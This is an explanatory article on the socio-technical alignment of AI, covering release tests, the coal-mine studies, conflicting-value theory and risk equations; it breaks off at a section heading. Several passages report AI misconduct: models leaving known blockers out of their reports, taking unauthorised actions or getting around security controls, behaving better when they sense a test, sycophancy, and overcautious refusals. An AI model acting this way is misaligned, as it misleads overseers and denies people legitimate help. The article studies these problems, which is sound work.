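# Socio-technical alignment of AI systems

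## Background: technical alignment and socio-technical systems

Socio-technical alignment is the fit between an AI system in use and its setting: the people who use its output, the people its output affects, the organisation that runs it, and the rules and values that apply to it. Technical alignment is narrower. It means a model reliably does what its developer or operator intends and stays within set safety limits. Developers assess it by testing the model itself. A hospital can still serve its patients badly with a model that passes all these tests. For example, the model's warnings might go to a nurse who has no authority to act on them, or the model might correctly follow a specification that the hospital got wrong.

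### How developers align a model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that stage, it continues a sentence in whatever way its training text makes likely, whether or not that is helpful. To get the behaviour they want, developers have to express it as a training signal, a number that rises when the model behaves as intended, and then adjust the model to raise that number.

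Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method of technical alignment. Human raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the LLM to produce answers that score well. In a common variant, an AI model replaces many of the raters. It compares answers using written principles, and its choices supply the training signal.

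In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) group these methods as learning from feedback. They distinguish them from a second family, which addresses distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. They criticize both families for relying on a fixed objective that comes from outside. Whoever recruited the raters or wrote the principles has already decided what a good answer is, and training does not revisit that decision.

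### What a release test observes

Developers test a model after training it. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which can work as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. Two of the counts OpenAI made before release show what such tests can do.

One was improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which covers the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, gives examples of these: unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access, and ways around security controls. The other was unreported obstacles. In these tests, something blocks the model's work, such as a missing file, and the testers check whether the model's final report mentions the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, has a page headed "Blocker Deception".

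OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in the simulated workplace than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), citing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but that the new one more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

One strength of tests like these is that the testers built the environment, so they know that the file is missing and can check the model's report against the truth. Another is that they can run the same task thousands of times on two models, which gives a cleaner comparison than any hospital or office could get from its daily work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

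These tests also provide little evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than its predecessor. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores from one model to the next mean that developers are losing ground. This is a problem of technical alignment, and better tests of the model might in principle solve it.

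No improvement of that kind would account for the people who use the model's output. Suppose a model compiles a weekly report on drug stocks for a hospital pharmacy, cannot open the file from one ward, and leaves out that ward's figures without saying so. The test records one omission whoever gets the report, but the consequences depend on the recipient. A pharmacist who knows the wards will probably spot the gap within a minute. If the report feeds an automatic ordering system, nobody may notice until the ward runs short.

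The count of improper actions has a similar limitation. One of the business scenarios OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra is sharing a dashboard too broadly. In a simulation, the test designer decides how broad is too broad, but in a hospital, the managers, the clinicians and the patients whose data the dashboard displays may disagree with one another. OpenAI found that extra confirmation steps and automated review improved the results further, but in a real workplace, a confirmation step protects the data only if the person confirming has time to read the message and knows enough to refuse.

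### The coal mines and joint optimisation

The idea that a machine's performance depends on the work organised around it is older than AI. Zhang and colleagues trace the word "socio-technical" to a 1951 study of British coal mining, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, wrote it with Ken Bamforth, a former miner.

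Before mechanisation, men worked at the coalface in pairs or very small groups, each on a short stretch of coal. They chose their own workmates and often made their own contract with the management. Each group did the whole job, from cutting the coal to loading it and propping up the roof, at its own pace and with little supervision. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy".

Coal-cutting machines and conveyors then made it possible to work a single continuous face up to 200 yards long. The longwall method divided the work into a fixed sequence spread over three shifts. One shift cut the coal, the next moved the conveyor and prepared the roadways, and the last loaded the loosened coal. An average face needed about forty men, most of whom now did one narrow task. The shifts depended on each other completely but hardly ever met. If the cutting shift left its work unfinished, the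 loaders found out when they arrived, and had to work harder for lower wages. Responsibility for the whole cycle passed from the men to managers, who could not see most of what happened along the dark, low tunnel.

The expected gains in output did not come. Men came to treat a low rate of work as normal. Some formed cliques for protection, and others looked out only for themselves. Shifts blamed one another for bad conditions, and many men coped by staying away. Trist and Bamforth attributed this to the new method rather than to faulty machinery or lazy miners. They argued that it had broken up the small groups that used to deal with the dangers and surprises of underground work, and had put nothing in their place.

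The 1951 study gives a detailed description but has no comparison group, so a sceptic could say that mechanised mining was unpleasant however it was organised. Later work by Trist and colleagues, collected in *Organizational Choice* (1963), goes a good way towards answering this objection. They compared longwall faces in the Durham coalfield where the equipment was similar but the work was organised differently. Output was higher and absence lower where the men shared all the tasks among themselves and each shift continued from wherever the last had stopped. Similar equipment therefore allowed different ways of organising the work, and the choice between them affected output.

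These studies led to the principle of joint optimisation, which is to design the work and the machine together because the best design for each depends on the other. Zhang and colleagues break the principle into two claims. The first is that social and technical components interact to affect whether a system succeeds. The second is that the two need a certain degree of fit before anyone can optimise them jointly. A company that picks the best machine and then arranges its staff around it, however carefully it makes each decision, will therefore often end up with a worse result than one that considers both at once.

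*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) applies the principle to AI. It starts from eight rules of thumb that Herrmann and co-workers had earlier distilled from 17 papers and checked against 306 problems in 13 workplaces and other settings. Only one of those cases involved AI, so Herrmann revised the rules using 18 further papers on designing AI for human use.

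Transparency is one example of what the revision changes. Engineers tend to treat it as a property of the software, which should display reasons for its output. Herrmann makes it a job for the whole system, including the people in it. Colleagues should help explain how the AI behaves, and anyone working with a result should be able to see which parts came from AI. Workers may also trust a tool because a respected colleague relies on it. Herrmann expects the arrangement to keep changing as workers find new uses for the tool, override it and reshape their tasks around it, so a good fit at installation can be lost later. These conclusions come from a literature review, not a trial, and Herrmann prefers the word "heuristics" to "principles" because any such rule is tentative in a field that changes so quickly.

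### A working definition

Based on this history, socio-technical alignment can be defined as how well a deployed AI system fits its users, the people it affects, the organisation around it, and the applicable rules and values. Writers still dispute how much the term should cover.

Imagine a hospital that installs software to predict which patients will get worse overnight.

- The users are the nurses who see its warnings. The software fits them if they can understand a warning, judge when to doubt it, and respond to it without neglecting something more urgent.
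- The people affected are the patients, most of whom will never see the screen. They need the warnings to be about as accurate for them as for the patients in the data the software learned from.
- The organisation is the hospital itself, the deployer, with its staffing levels, its shift handovers and its customs about who may wake a doctor at three in the morning.
- The rules and values include medical device law, data protection and professional duties, along with commitments such as equal treatment that people may hold firmly without ever having put them into a form anyone could test.

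Anyone who builds, runs, uses, regulates or is affected by the system is a stakeholder. A mismatch between any of these parts is a socio-technical misalignment, and it can occur even when the model works as designed. For example, the software may send an accurate warning to a ward that has one nurse on duty and no doctor within reach.

Fit is a matter of degree, and improving it in one respect can worsen it in another. If the software gave fewer warnings, it would suit the nurses better but miss some patients. Fit also depends on where a model is used. The same software may suit a large teaching hospital and fail in a rural clinic, so nobody can certify its fit by examining the software alone.

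### One word, three scales

People use "socio-technical" for at least three different objects of study, and switching between them causes much confusion. The smallest is one person using one tool, such as a nurse deciding whether to believe a warning. The next is an organisation, where the questions concern workflow, staffing and authority, as they did in the mines. The largest is society, where researchers ask how the medical profession, public trust or the distribution of care changes once thousands of hospitals use similar software.

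Zhang and colleagues use "socio-technical" at all three scales within a few pages. They illustrate the gap between development and deployment with a single user who has to word requests to ChatGPT carefully to get what they need. They trace the term to the coal industry, where it applied to organisations. Their formal model represents populations of humans and AI systems that live together in a society. All three uses are legitimate, but evidence at one scale does not automatically carry over to another. An experiment may show that doctors make better decisions with a tool, but a hospital may still gain nothing from it because the results arrive after the ward round. A tool that helps every hospital that buys it may widen the gap between those hospitals and the ones that cannot afford it. The definition above covers all three scales, though most available measurements concern a person with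 a tool or a single organisation.

### Why so much of the evidence is medical

Most of those measurements come from medicine, largely because the field documents its requirements and outcomes. Manufacturers of medical software have to state what the product is for, and this "intended purpose" largely determines whether medical device law applies. Clinicians work to published guidelines, so researchers can check a tool's recommendations against them. Patient records contain diagnoses, treatments and deaths. Medicine also has a long history of controlled trials, which compare people who get a new treatment with people who do not. By contrast, an office that adopts an AI system for drafting memos usually has no written standard for a good memo and no record of the harm caused by bad ones.

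Developers also test the models alone on medical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which graders score the model's answers against physician-written criteria. Researchers can therefore compare how well a model answers with how well people do when they rely on it, which few other fields allow.

Medicine is not a typical setting, however. Many of the people who use AI systems in it have years of training and could lose their licences, and regulators watch it more closely than they watch most industries. If a capable system fails to fit a hospital, similar systems are unlikely to do much better in places with fewer checks. Success in a hospital is harder to generalise from, because the training and the checks may have contributed to it.

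## Conceptual arguments: what socio-technical alignment adds and what critics say

The case for looking beyond the model is a short argument about intent. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, states its conclusion plainly: a system can carry out its operator's wishes faithfully and still work against the public. In steps, the argument is:

1. A technically aligned system does what its developer or operator intends and stays within set safety limits.
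2. These intentions can conflict with the interests or rights of other people.
3. Even when they do not, the results depend on how people and organisations respond to the system.
4. So a technically aligned system can still harm people or fail them.
5. A system that does this fits its setting badly.
6. Technical alignment is therefore not enough for socio-technical alignment.

### Does the argument work?

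In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) argues that a system can keep to good safety limits and still do harm. Baum imagines a war that two countries fight purely for economic gain, using autonomous weapons that follow international law and the rules of engagement almost without fault. Baum calls these weapons safe because they hardly ever malfunction in the uses their makers intended. But the war is unjust, and limits on how a weapon behaves in battle don't settle whether anyone should have sent it there.

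Conflicting interests also arise in ordinary business. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, imagine a developer called Mark, whose recommendation model keeps people engaged on a social network. The model works, but Mark learns that it has also sharply increased political polarisation, and he changes nothing. Economists call such effects externalities because they fall on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them. A perfectly altruistic operator would take these effects into account, and the conflict would disappear. However, Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or fails to notice when it changes, becomes a dictator.

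Harm can also occur when nobody has bad intentions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, which a judge sees before deciding whether to release the defendant before trial. Suppose the developer guarantees that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below a given percentage. The guarantee depends on the judge following the recommendations. Even though the scores stay the same, a judge who follows only some recommendations in effect moves the thresholds, and one who overrides them mainly for defendants of one race may make the guarantee worthless.

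A sceptic could accept all of this and find it trivial. A getaway car also does what its driver wants, and the police can arrest the driver without needing a concept of misaligned cars. Korinek and Balwit's discussion of surveillance suggests a reply. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments could afford to watch only a few important suspects, so a law against mass surveillance would have been unnecessary. AI made surveillance cheap, and rules that used to be adequate no longer are. This reply works where AI changes what operators can do. Otherwise, existing law may be enough, and calling the problem misalignment adds little.

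Some popular examples do not support the argument. Wa Nkongolo lists Amazon's hiring AI alongside Facebook's recommendation algorithms as models that can behave as intended and still do harm. Korinek and Balwit treat a very similar case as a technical failure, because the developer, Ted, did not get what he wanted. He leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applications, hoping to avoid racial bias, but the program picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. A biased hiring tool is comparable to Mark's social network only if the employer was content with the bias.

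### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, tries to explain where such failures come from. The starting point is the principal-agent model in economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). The agent may have different aims, and usually knows more about the work. Consider a homeowner who hires a builder. Economists distinguish three gaps in what the homeowner can know:

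- **Adverse selection:** before hiring, the homeowner cannot fully judge the builder's skill.
- **Moral hazard:** during the work, the homeowner cannot see whether the builder is cutting corners behind the plaster.
- **Non-verifiability:** afterwards, both may know what happened, but neither can prove it to a court.

If the homeowner had full information, they could in theory write a contract that rewards good work, and even a selfish builder would do it. But a builder who wants exactly what the homeowner wants may still do the wrong job when information is incomplete. So among people, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem.

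LaCroix argues that an AI system, unlike a builder who arrives with their own aims, has only the objective that people give it. Since nobody can specify a complex objective completely, a bad specification can cause misalignment by itself. LaCroix therefore says that misalignment can arise when a person delegates a task to an AI system whose objective differs from the person's true objective, or when one of them has information that the other lacks. Because there is usually more than one person to satisfy, LaCroix includes principals as a third axis of misalignment, alongside objectives and information.

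The objectives axis concerns how well the formal objective captures the real one. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, whose stated purpose is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so developers train the model on a measurable proxy, past arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crime has occurred. The model rates heavily policed districts as risky because they produce more arrests, and the police then send more officers there, who make more arrests. The model predicts arrests well, even though they are a poor proxy for crime.

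The information axis concerns whether people can understand, monitor and verify what the system does. Suppose the hospital software that predicts which patients will get worse overnight has the right target, and everyone involved wants the same thing. The hospital then replaces its bedside monitors, and the predictions become less accurate because the new readings differ slightly from those the model learned from. Months may pass before anyone notices, because nobody can tell from a score how the software arrived at it.

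LaCroix also uses this axis for what AI researchers call inner alignment, which is whether a model learns the objective it was trained on. The axis fits inner alignment poorly, because a model that has learned to pursue something else is already going wrong, even if its developer can see inside it perfectly.

The principals axis concerns whose aims count. A hospital might use software to decide which patients can go home before noon. The managers want free beds, the software frees them, and anyone can inspect how it works. But a patient who lives alone might have been better off staying another night. LaCroix argues more generally that a system can be almost perfectly accurate and transparent and still serve one group at the expense of another.

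LaCroix claims that the axes are analytically distinct, in that each can fail while the others hold, but in practice they affect each other. For example, the districts that get the most police attention have the least power to correct the model. Fixing one axis can also make another harder to fix. Consulting more groups makes it harder to write one objective for all of them, and a more faithful objective may require so much data and such a complex model that fewer people can check it.

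LaCroix divides the people involved into "shareholders", who build, run, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. On this account, misalignment is worst where the two groups do not overlap. The division is rather coarse, since it groups a nurse who has to use the software with the company that sells it.

LaCroix expects the difficulty to grow as models become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded partly because it had a narrow goal that scientists could state formally and few people whose aims might conflict. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim and does not test it. OpenAI reported a drop in serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra, but this does not count against the claim, because OpenAI decided what to flag and the drop is therefore not evidence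 about conflicts between groups.

LaCroix makes the bolder claim that, for complex objectives, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. Measuring the gap between a proxy and the true objective would require formalising the true objective, LaCroix argues, and anyone who could do that would simply use it as a better proxy. This conclusion is too strong. A hospital, for example, can count how many patients die within a year of discharge. The figure comes too late to guide the training of this year's model and leaves out much that patients care about, but it can still reveal that the model's proxy was a bad one. LaCroix's argument does rule out a single score for alignment as a whole. LaCroix suggests asking instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that.

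LaCroix therefore concludes that alignment is a matter of governance. Regulators, safety boards and liability law influence which objectives developers may pursue. Audits, incident reports and independent evaluators spread information. Public consultation and representation widen the set of people whose aims count. The argument establishes that engineering alone cannot align AI systems, because no engineer has the authority to decide whose interests should prevail. The claim that governance is the "primary medium" of alignment is less convincing, since auditors have little to report if they can't reliably test a model. LaCroix accepts that the account complements technical work and does not replace it.

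### Where the definitions disagree

Korinek and Balwit draw a simpler distinction, between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. Direct alignment requires working out the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. Working out the goal is much harder for social alignment, because many people have a say in it.

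In a variation on the story of Mark, the software and the polarisation are the same, but Mark is dismayed. Korinek and Balwit call this case a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the model too narrow a goal. The classification therefore depends heavily on the operator's state of mind, and an outsider who looked only at the software and its effects could not tell the two cases apart.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls for aligning AI systems and institutions together. The stack runs from users and their AI systems, through platforms and companies, to markets and democratic institutions. Wa Nkongolo relabels the layers as technical, organisational and institutional. Values get lost as they pass up the stack. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system records engagement, the company counts daily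 active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on the two usual ways of representing values. A list of preferences records that someone keeps scrolling but not whether they are glad of it. A written principle such as "be helpful" does not settle whether a model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick" models of value, which would record why a person holds a value and how it relates to others. By their own account, this work is still mostly theoretical.

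Baum classifies alignment by its aim, scope and constituency. The aim is the kind of standard the system should meet, such as safety, ethics, law or the user's intent. The scope is whether that standard applies to the outcome or to how the system achieved it. The constituency is the individual or group whose standard it is.

Selbst and colleagues had made a related point about fairness several years earlier. Computer scientists routinely describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. For fairness, they argue, this abstraction is a mistake, because fairness belongs to courts and workplaces, not to the software inside them. They describe five traps:

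- **Framing** leaves out part of the system that determines the outcome, such as the judge who reads the risk score.
- **Portability** moves a tool to a setting that works differently. French engineers designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because they had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.
- **Formalism** reduces fairness to a formula. In American law, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical.
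- **Ripple effects** occur when a tool changes the setting around it. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who would run the machines and interpret the images.
- **Solutionism** assumes that the answer must involve technology, so nobody asks whether to build the tool at all.

These accounts agree that the operator's intent is not enough, but they differ on what should replace it.

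| Account | What it judges | Against what standard | Is full alignment possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Balwit | An AI system's goals and choices | Preferences that society broadly shares | Only where people agree |
| LaCroix | The delegation of a task to an AI system | The aims of a stated set of people | Not for complex systems |
| Edelman and colleagues | AI systems and institutions together | What people value | An ambition, with many open questions |
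| Baum | An AI agent's behaviour | Any standard, once named | Perhaps not for all standards at once |
| Selbst and colleagues | Technology, people and institutions together | Fairness as the setting defines it | No final solution, only a process |

A diagnostic model that is always right but that nobody can check could count as aligned for Korinek and Balwit, who look at its goals and choices, and for Baum, who looks at its behaviour. LaCroix would say it fails on the information axis. The difference matters in a hospital, because a doctor who cannot check the model cannot know that it is always right.

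A deeper disagreement concerns existing institutions. Korinek and Balwit say that a company's AI system can be socially aligned while it takes customers from a rival, because society permits competition. Edelman and colleagues count markets among the things that need aligning. This disagreement shows that the idea of fit is ambiguous. A tool can perfectly fit a hospital's staff, its budget and every applicable rule even if the hospital neglects some of its patients. Anyone who judges fit therefore has to allow that the organisation may need to change.

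### Is the term too broad to test?

The term "sociotechnical alignment" is used in so many ways that critics can reasonably ask whether it means anything definite. Edelman and colleagues, who favour the general approach, warn that it could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. The word "alignment" alone has a similar problem. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier researchers who called it an "empty signifier", a word that people use without any agreed meaning.

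Baum's answer is to name the standard whenever alignment is assessed. In one example, Peter asks an AI agent, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant, and Adam gets the table by threatening the shift manager. The outcome is what Peter wanted, and the method also suits him if he approves of threats, but it seriously violates the ethical standards of the wider community. Whether Adam is aligned can therefore be answered only relative to a named standard. Baum then defines the degree of alignment as a quantity that rises with the share of an agent's behaviour, across the relevant situations, that meets that standard.

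The same approach works for a hospital. It replaces the untestable claim that the overnight software is socio-technically aligned with two questions that anyone with the records can answer: whether nurses responded within fifteen minutes to nine out of ten correct warnings, and whether that was equally true for patients of different ethnic groups. Nobody can model a whole society, so Selbst and colleagues add a rule to keep such tests manageable. The tester draws a boundary around at least one technical and one social element, such as the software and the nurse, and says what lies outside it.

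The objection applies to the term on its own, but not to a claim that specifies the standard, the setting and the people concerned. Two difficulties remain. First, Baum's share-of-behaviour measure counts every action equally, so an agent that makes one fatal error in a thousand actions scores better than one that makes two trivial errors. Second, a hospital may pass ten narrow tests but have left out the one that mattered most to its patients.

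### Can any design satisfy conflicting values?

Different people's preferences may not combine into one consistent ranking. This is a problem for a common view of alignment, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that a system serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. Suppose three people rank three policies for a chatbot. Ann prefers A to B to C, Ben prefers B to C to A, and Carla prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking.

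Condorcet noticed this in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. Suppose a rule always turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, one person's preferences determine the group's ranking.

Using numerical scores avoids the circle, but someone still has to choose how to combine them. For example, one policy might give three people benefits of 10, 10 and 1, while another gives each of them 6. A utilitarian, who adds the benefits, prefers the first policy by 21 to 18. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who looks at the worst-off person, prefers the second by 6 to 1, so no design can satisfy both.

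Korinek and Balwit reply that alignment does not need a complete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C and disagree only about B and C. The result is a partial ordering, and they call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict it. This makes social alignment possible in principle, but the larger and more varied the group, the less it agrees on. The definition also doesn't settle contested choices, where guidance matters most. To extend the ordering, Korinek and Balwit also count near-universal agreement, but this helps only if rights protect the few who disagree.

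Edelman and colleagues propose changing what people are asked, using a method called moral graph elicitation. Klingefjord and co-workers tried it on the question of how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. An LLM interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in answering her, rather than asking for their preferences, which would divide people into two camps. One participant who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two considerations would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and these judgements formed a graph. Instead of counting votes for each value, the researchers used an algorithm to work out from the graph which values were wisest by the group's own comparisons.

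In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, because people often accept decisions they would not have made themselves. But the participants came from one country, and the method does not cover turning the winning values into a chatbot's answers. Klingefjord is also a co-author of *Full-Stack Alignment*, so this is not an independent assessment.

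Other philosophers hope that a fair procedure could make a system legitimate even if people still disagree about values. LaCroix grants that this would reduce conflict over who decides. But a fair procedure would not make the chosen proxy accurate or the model easier to inspect, and people with more power and expertise would still have more influence over the procedure.

Complete moral agreement would not settle what AI systems should do either. In another of Baum's stories, humanity discovers the one true moral theory and builds it into every household robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, and the robot never returns, because the theory requires it to help people in greater need. Yet the family has a legitimate, if modest, claim to have its own robot do the shopping.

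The objection is therefore correct about perfect alignment, but it does not follow that all designs are equally good. A hospital that knows its software will disappoint someone can still find out who, ask whether the disappointment is justified, and give those people a way to complain.

### Human feedback as a route to safety

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between answers, is the largest practical attempt to fit one model to many people's values. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that it has improved LLMs but call it "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe and ethical. They criticize the popular goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless.

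They first point out that developers define these words loosely. In an influential experiment, Anthropic's researchers mostly let the paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Raters who need the work have a reason to give the answers they think their employers, most of them Western, want. The goals also conflict. A model that always helps will help with harmful requests, while an overcautious one may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

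Training can also make an LLM less honest by making it sycophantic. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, sometimes even over correct ones. The reward model learns to predict their choices, so it picks up the same bias and can pass it on to the LLM trained on its scores. Even if a developer trained the LLM exactly as planned, a hospital doctor who asks it for a second opinion on a mistaken diagnosis might get agreement.

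LaCroix adds that the usual training erases disagreement among raters. If six raters in ten prefer a blunt answer and four prefer a gentle one, a single reward model will score the blunt answer higher, and training will push the LLM towards bluntness for everyone. Researchers have developed alternatives, such as "jury learning", which keeps the judgements of different evaluators separate. LaCroix expects companies to keep averaging raters' preferences unless someone commits them to an alternative, because a product that behaves consistently is easier to sell.

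Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace the problem to what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software can do so many things that nobody can fully state what it should and should not do. A general-purpose LLM has no clear boundary to its intended use, so conflicts between its goals are unavoidable. They recommend smaller models with limited purposes, for which engineers can write proper requirements. Developers have largely done the opposite, and two years later LaCroix describes LLMs as increasingly marketed for general use.

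This critique shows that feedback from raters cannot settle what a model should do in every setting. At times it claims more, as when it concludes that such training does not make systems safer, though it also acknowledges that the training helps block undesirable outputs. A model that gives dangerous advice less often is safer in most places where people might use it, even without an agreed definition of harm.

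### Can a good setting make up for an untrustworthy model?

Critics from the technical side might raise the opposite worry, that staff cannot make up for an AI failure they do not know about. A hospital could have enough nurses, clear lines of authority and sensible rules, but an AI agent that hides failed tasks or changes records nobody asked it to touch. GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports, which shows that the risk is real.

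The main accounts do not offer governance in place of technical work. If they did, this objection would be serious. Korinek and Balwit say that rules for operators are enough only if the operators obey them and the AI systems do what their operators intend. Baum proposes that an ethical system will in practice also be a safe one. The apparent counterexample is a shopping robot that shoves a bystander aside to save a child from a bus. Baum replies that this need not be a malfunction, since a well-designed robot might do the same again.

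People can compensate for some faults. A doctor who reads every note before signing it can safely use dictation software that often misspells drug names, because the errors are visible and the doctor expects them. Hidden or unpredictable faults are much harder to manage.

Such checks are also slow. David Krueger, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, points out that an organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI system could act on it in milliseconds. The faster AI systems become, the more an organisation gives up by keeping people involved. An organisation whose checks make up for an unreliable model today may drop them once its managers decide that they take too long.

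### Does the framing distract from severe risks?

Someone mainly worried that advanced AI could kill everyone might see socio-technical alignment as a distraction. Attention and money are limited, and research on how nurses respond to warnings does not stop a powerful system from escaping control. Expanding "alignment" to cover staffing and consultation could dilute the one field that deals with the worst outcomes.

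Other critics make the reverse complaint. An article in The Conversation, written when OpenAI was planning to align "superintelligent" AI, argues that talk of alignment draws attention away from bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. It also says that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, when public debate and democratic institutions should decide this.

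Krueger, a researcher who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, rejects the choice between the two. He argues that extreme risks are themselves partly a problem of incentives, because safety from extinction is a common good. Everyone benefits from it, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and the owner bears almost none of it. Krueger says he would like to think he would turn the money down, but that someone will probably run such systems if they exist.

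He calls a related problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it grows. Between those two points, technical progress could increase the danger. The argument assumes that customers and regulators will tolerate useful but untrustworthy systems, but this tolerance depends on institutions and could change.

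Krueger also doubts that perfect technical alignment would be enough. If AI obeyed its users, it would be as if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter, and people would start exploiting weaknesses in laws and norms that nobody had been clever enough to exploit before. This could end in something like anarchy, though Krueger allows that norms might adapt if the change were gradual. If AI obeyed its developer instead, power would be extremely concentrated, as if only the head of OpenAI had woken up smarter.

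This is a good reason to count institutions and incentives among the causes of severe risk, but it does not make every socio-technical study relevant to that risk. Work on liability, international agreements or who may stop a deployment is directly relevant, while work on hospital workflow mostly is not and has to be justified by its benefit to patients. The worry about dilution is therefore reasonable when deciding how to divide a budget, but it is not a reason to define the problem as purely technical.

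### Is technical alignment necessary or sufficient?

Technical alignment is not sufficient. Mark's recommendation model did what he wanted but harmed the public, and the court software can produce the same scores in a fair courtroom and an unfair one.

Whether technical alignment is necessary for socio-technical alignment depends on whose intentions count. Suppose a bank manager tells an AI system to reject loan applicants from one ethnic group. If the system refuses, it disobeys its operator but serves the public better. Korinek and Balwit favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems for this kind of reason. Obedience to the operator is therefore not necessary, and can sometimes make things worse. But if the developer designed the system to refuse, it is still technically aligned with the developer's intentions.

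The dictation software is a better counterexample. It regularly fails to do what its developer and the hospital want, but the hospital can still use it well because a doctor catches the mistakes. Strictly speaking, then, technical alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary.

AI systems almost always need some reliability, and how much depends on the setting. A tool can be fairly unreliable if its errors are obvious and easy to correct, but an agent that orders drugs overnight, with nobody awake to check, has to be right nearly every time and has to report when it has failed. A developer who does not know which of these jobs a model will do cannot tell whether it is reliable enough.

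## Formal models: putting fit and conflicting interests into numbers

Engineers who know what job a system will do usually want to put a number on its risk so they can compare two designs or decide whether a safeguard is worth having. Two kinds of formal model include socio-technical alignment in this calculation. One adds a term for fit to the standard equation for accident risk. The other comes from medical decision theory and can show why the same accurate model suits some people but not others.

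### A variable for fit

Risk analysts often use a definition that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. It describes risk, R, as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario (s), its likelihood (f) and its consequences (c):

R = {⟨s, f, c⟩}

To get a single figure, an analyst can multiply each likelihood by a measure of the harm and add up the results.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, looked through standards, textbooks and recent research for a risk equation with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisation work together. They found none. A textbook by Dan Hendrycks came closest, since it multiplies the probability and severity of each hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it. Methods of hazard analysis do examine interactions, but they identify dangers and don't measure them. Flehmig and colleagues therefore put a new variable,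 STA (for socio-technical alignment), in front of the triplets:

R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA can take any value above 0, up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. A value below 1 means that the AI system, its operators and the organisation work together well enough to reduce the risk, and a value above 1 means that mismatches between them increase it.

The variable has three components. The technical component measures transparency, meaning whether the system or its developers explain its task, internal operation, intended conditions of use and limits. This differs from technical alignment in the usual sense, because a transparent model can still be unreliable. The human component covers the operators' competence, prior knowledge and trust in the system. The organisational component covers safety culture and the quality of training. All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1.

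### The hydrogen case

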